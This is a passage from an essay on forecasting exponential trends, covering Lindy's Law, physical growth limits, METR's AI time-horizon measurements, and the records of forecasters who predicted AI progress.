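The logistic model was much less useful for finding the ceiling. The second curve levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. In 2020 Apple's M1 chip, made by TSMC, had 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, or 13 times that density. Burg and Ausubel had allowed that new technology might overcome the limits they saw, but a forecaster who took the better-fitting curve as a prediction would have been wrong within a few years.

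### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed in 2026 that, by default, we should expect a trend nobody understands to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He calls this Lindy's Law, and compares it to walking past a geyser knowing only when it last erupted. An eruption within the next hour is extremely unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

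The rule follows from assuming that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted a years and will last T years in total, then a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years if a/T is no more than a/(a + s), so the chance of that is

a / (a + s)

The chance of waiting more than an hour for the second geyser is 10/70, so the chance that it erupts within the hour is 86%. Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, as he reports.

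He also says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". Under this assumption seven years is the median, because the chance of the trend lasting at least that much longer is 7/(7 + 7), or one half. The average is infinite, because the chance of the trend lasting falls so slowly over time.

The formula describes a Pareto distribution, in which long lifetimes are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. The general version is (a/(a + s))^α, where a larger α makes the chance of a long life fall faster. Alexander's 22% requires α to be 1. If α is 2, the average remaining life really is seven years, but the other results change.

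| For a trend that is seven years old | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within two years | 22% | 40% |
| Chance of lasting seven more years | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of lasting thirty more years | 19% | 4% |
| Median remaining life | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Average remaining life | infinite | 7 years |

Alexander himself wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI. Assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment is reasonable for a geyser, but people do not start asking about a technology at random. They may notice it when it is adding the most each year, which on a logistic curve happens at half the ceiling, with only one doubling left. If that is typical, the rule overestimates how much longer the trends people argue over will last.

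The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and counting from that year reduces the chance that the trend will end within two years to 18%. If AI is instead treated as part of Kurzweil's trend in computing since about 1910, the chance is below 2%.

By 1965, jets had been raising the airspeed record for twenty years, so the rule would have given the trend an even chance of lasting twenty more, but the record then rose by only 6%. Moore's law was ten years old in 1975, so the rule would have given it a 20% chance of lasting another forty years, which it roughly did, though at a slower pace. A fair test of the rule would sample many trends at random dates and check whether half of them lasted as long again.

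Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. He argues that someone who says AI progress will stop short of a particular level should either describe the limit and how they calculated it, or explain why they don't expect the trend to last as long again as it already has. This is reasonable, and it should apply equally to anyone who extends the trend by thirty years, because the rule makes that long a continuation unlikely.

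### Limits that can be calculated

A forecaster who knows what limits the growth can do better than a default. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy can't keep growing at its present pace for another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

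Growth might not have to use more atoms, because people also pay for better films and medicines. Karnofsky accepts that such an economy is imaginable, but thinks it would require a more radical change than any in human history. The exact limit makes little difference to when growth would have to stop. If each atom could support a million times as much economic value, 2% annual growth would use up the extra room in about 700 years.

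Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) collects similar calculations for computing and energy by the physicists Seth Lloyd and Tom Murphy. The table adds Karnofsky's figure and converts the years into approximate numbers of doublings.

| Growing quantity | Assumed growth | Limit | Years left | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of a one-kilogram machine | Doubling every two years | The laws of physics | 250 | 125 |
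| Energy use | 2.3% a year | Solar panels on all the Earth's land | Under 350 | 11 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The whole output of the sun | 1,350 | 44 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | All the stars in the galaxy | 2,500 | 82 |
| World economy | 2% a year | One of today's economies per atom in the galaxy | 8,200 | 234 |

These limits rule out endless growth, but most are too distant to help forecast 2060. A logistic curve with a ceiling 125 doublings away would look exponential for the next century. Growth can also slow long before it reaches these limits, as the world economy's did without any shortage of atoms. Center on Long-Term Risk cites estimates that the economy grew by 5.9% in 1965 and 3.5% in 2012. If it had kept growing at the 1965 rate, it would have been almost twice as large by 2012.

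Even if growth has a limit, it doesn't have to slow down steadily from now on. Karnofsky doesn't think gradual stagnation is the most likely future, because economic growth has sped up over thousands of years. He thinks it could speed up again if people learned to copy human minds or built sufficiently advanced AI, and that a catastrophe could end it abruptly. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them in about 20 years.

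Bess follows Kurzweil's claim that progress itself keeps accelerating to its logical conclusion. If the rate of progress doubles in 14 years, then in seven, then in three and a half, the fifteenth doubling comes about 28 years from now and takes around eight hours. All later doublings would also fit within the 28 years, so the model predicts an infinite rate of progress by then. Something would have to stop the acceleration first, but we can't tell from the model what it would be.

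Exponential trends often reach economic limits long before physical ones. *The real cost of sequencing* mentions Rock's law, which holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, a factory that costs $20 billion today would cost about $20 trillion in forty years, roughly two-thirds of what the American economy now produces in a year. Unless chipmakers find a cheaper method, investors will stop paying for denser chips centuries before anyone reaches Lloyd's limit.

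## Forecasts of AI capability as a current test

Most long-range forecasts take decades to score, but people can already check some forecasts of AI capability from 2025 and early 2026. Some forecasters extended a growth curve and others predicted it would flatten. Both groups used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and METR has since measured newer models.

### How METR measures time horizon

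An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security, and a computer can check the result.

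METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model with tools for running code then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and σ(x) is the logistic function, e^x / (1 + e^x). The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

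If β is 0.8, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by 43%, and the 50% horizon is 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would complete 80% of tasks that take about 85 minutes.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long the model works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies from one eight-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

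The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The figures up to November 2025 come from the table METR (2026) published in January, after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
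| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

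The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is more than 12 times the lower end. That is a gap of 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. When a model can do nearly all the tasks in the set, few are left to test how much further it can go.

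METR published an update in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

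### How fast the horizon has grown

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. In its January table, METR gives 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These are growth rates of 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. In two years, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 66 hours at the slowest of these rates and to about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work, at the fastest.

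*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on this while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't once it is a large part.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

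It makes sense that the doubling time is more robust, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to unusually fast people, it would have underestimated recent models' horizons, and the true growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

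The record is good evidence that the quantity has grown exponentially, which is the first of the three steps from curve to capability. It is weaker evidence about the current growth rate, and since May 2026 the measurements have been least reliable for the models people most want to know about.

### Schrittwieser's forecast

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared commentary on AI to commentary in the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already made it obvious. He wrote that people saw AI make mistakes and concluded that it would never do the work at a human level, while others tried two successive models, noticed little difference and decided that progress had stopped.

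The second habit resembles the laboratory finding that people extrapolate exponential growth less accurately when they see more closely spaced values. But Schrittwieser did not measure how common either habit was, and a commentator who accepts METR's curve could still be sceptical for other reasons, such as doubting that success on METR's tasks will carry over to ordinary jobs. The comparison with Covid-19 is also weak because epidemiologists knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others, whereas nobody has an equally simple explanation of why time horizons double. Even Covid-19 cases fell well below their early exponential curve within weeks.

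Schrittwieser made a testable forecast that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He based it on METR's trend in time horizons at 50% success. At the time, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take 1.8 more doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken until late August 2026, so he was expecting slightly faster growth.

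He was right at 50% success, and early. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, although the lower end of the estimate's interval did not. Mythos Preview's result in May removed most of the remaining doubt.

The forecast was wrong at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, half of what the forecast requires. That error is small because the horizon doubles every four to seven months, so the curve was a good guide to test results under either reading.

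It is less clear whether Schrittwieser's prediction came true as he worded it. An employer told that a system could work alone for a day would expect it to succeed more than half the time. METR says that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to a day's work by someone who knows the project.

### The curve that levelled off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fitted a slowdown just as well. They took the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid curve to their horizons:

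h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, where a sigmoid stops speeding up and begins to slow down, came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models released just before and after the inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's older estimates. The curve must have been near 100 minutes then, so its ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

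Ge and colleagues chose to measure fit by mean squared error, which was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This measure favours a curve that is accurate for the newest models. A ten-minute error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 6% of its horizon, counts a hundred times as much as a one-minute error for GPT-4, nearly a fifth of its horizon. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them.

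METR rejects sigmoid fits for two reasons. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and, as with logistic forecasts in general, small changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously when only the early part of the curve is available.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, with a reason for expecting a slowdown. They separated a model's basic abilities from its ability to reason step by step, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024:

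h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues model AI capability as the product of basic abilities and reasoning, each of which follows a sigmoid curve. Because the two multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the total growing after basic abilities have begun to flatten. They proved that a product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, although the growth rate falls along the way. They put the inflection point at November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off unless someone found another improvement as important as reasoning.

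Later models did not follow the simple sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the older tasks, above the sigmoid's ceiling of about 200 minutes. Its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone proved little. Opus 4.6 came out four days before the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, 3.6 times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, its horizon on the older tasks would still be more than twice the ceiling.

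The two-part model is harder to test because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and flatten only afterwards, by which time METR's older tasks had become too easy. Both the model and the exponential were probably too low before July. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes every seven months gives about six hours in July 2026, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February was twice that.

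Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They wrote that they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued growth plausible too. The failure of their curve therefore doesn't refute their argument that the same data can support very different forecasts. But it does count against their stronger conclusion that a plateau was "highly plausible", at least one as early as their simple curve implied. They can still attribute the continued growth to a new breakthrough, but unless they specify in advance what counts as one, no result could show that the two-part model is wrong.

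### Exponential in which unit

A quantity can grow exponentially in one unit and in a straight line in another. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Naam, a rise of about five ECI points has gone with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If E is the rise in points, the horizon is therefore multiplied by

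2^(E/5)

When the index rises by the same number of points every year, the horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025 with its own version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's chart.

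The same AI models show steady progress on the ECI and explosive growth in time horizons. Similarly, chess computers' ratings rose roughly steadily while their speed grew exponentially. It is therefore misleading to say that AI capability itself grows exponentially, because capability has no natural unit.

Equal ratios of human working time don't always represent equal progress in AI, even though hours may seem the more natural choice of scale because people understand them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both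 are tenfold increases.

This could explain part of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings longer, and 2.3 of those doublings lie in the range where Fithian found that extra task length made little difference. Outside that range, the same improvement in the models would lengthen the horizon less. But Opus 4.6 more than doubled the horizon within three months, above that range, if METR's estimate is roughly right.

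The choice of unit matters less for predicting dates. If every five-point gain on the ECI corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, extending the ECI's straight line gives the same date for a 40-hour horizon as extending the exponential in time horizon. The straight line is therefore no reason to expect a later date, but it should make forecasters more careful about assuming that a tenfold longer horizon makes an AI system ten times as useful.

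The unit also affects what counts as acceleration. If the index speeds up, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening there. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this number.

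Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If METR is right about AI's contribution, extending the old curve would give dates that are too late.

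### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. Most jobs, by contrast, depend on other people and on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to activities beyond software, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, though much of the data was less reliable. It found similar exponential trends, but horizons at any one time differed greatly between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

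OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence about real work because it estimates how often AI systems complete tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. Naam concluded from these data that the systems reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, even after he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimated about nine minutes from similar Google data. He calculated that time horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

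Part of the gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the work might finish up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a longer task on METR's scale than on OpenAI's. Adjusting for a factor of ten leaves a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI, or less than two doublings.

Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasters assume. The table gives a rough check of this claim by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's published success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

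| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is nearly as fast as on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and at that rate it would take about 19 months to double. Naam's pessimism is therefore justified for reliable work, but much less so for work that succeeds half the time.

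The 80% figures are less reliable, because they extend the formula to tasks much shorter than those in either group. They would also be too low if some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a system would then have to succeed at 94% of the rest, which would limit it to much shorter tasks. Naam tried to correct for this, but it is hard to know how large the correction should be. The change over time is also uncertain, since OpenAI's researchers may have given the systems harder tasks as the models improved.

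Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two growth rates is used. The 33-fold gap between the horizon for real work and the test-based horizon is about five doublings. The horizon for real work will reach the present test-based level in about two years if it doubles every five months, but in about eight years if it doubles every 19 months.

Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's systems succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor the training of a model but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. AI is close to being able to do some parts of research and far from being able to do others, so its research ability is hard to describe as a single level.

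METR's November tests suggest that judgment is among the difficult parts. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can easily use reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder when its value may take months to appear.

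AI can be very useful without doing a job alone. In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep its coding systems for three months, though people may answer differently when the choice is hypothetical. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. So far, systems with longer horizons on test tasks have been more useful assistants, but they have not been able to run the research themselves.

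### How the forecasters did

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised one of the first systematic tests of AI forecasts in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four sets of test questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the best system then scored about 7%, their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on an exam covering many academic subjects, forecasting 57% when the result was 67.5%.

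A better grasp of exponential growth would not have made the forecasters accurate. If the mathematics score had doubled in a year, it would have reached 14%. Google's Minerva set the record. It was a large model trained further on scientific papers, and its final answer to each problem was the most common of many it generated. Forecasters could hardly have predicted that improvement by extending a curve. Progress was slower than they had predicted on the contest's test of whether image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

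In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

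These are serious errors, and the most accurate general forecasters made the larger ones. However, the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because the same surge in AI research affected all of them. The same forecasters overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

More recent forecasters had METR's trend to work with but still tended to guess too low. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she chose a median of 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By 5 March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. With ten months left, one more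 doubling would reach her median, and doubling every four months would bring the horizon to nearly 70 hours.

Cotra followed the advice about exponential growth and even allowed for some acceleration. Her forecast was low because she assumed too long a doubling time. The forecast may be impossible to score properly, though, because most of its range was above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models had reached 30 to 40 hours. But Todd calculated this from Anthropic's index rather than from tests on tasks of that length.

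Expectations have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. METR put GPT-5, the best model that month, at just over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before and adjusted his expectations accordingly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, which was too low if METR's assessment of Anthropic is correct.

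*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, looks too fast or too slow depending on the comparison. Naam finds that it overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Mowshowitz interprets METR's assessment to mean that the acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by helping people with small pieces of work.

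Forecasts for broader kinds of AI have also moved later. In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI was around 2026. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028. The expected wait had shrunk from about three years to about two, although a little over three years had passed.

The question's details make this weaker evidence of slow progress than it seems. A single system has to do well on two written tests, learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play, and pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. AI companies have little reason to build one system that does all of this, or to arrange the tests. Some of the delay may therefore reflect a lack of interest in the criteria, much as the airspeed record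 stopped rising when nobody wanted to pay for a faster aircraft. But the forecasters of 2023 could read the same criteria, so they were still too optimistic about when a system would meet them.
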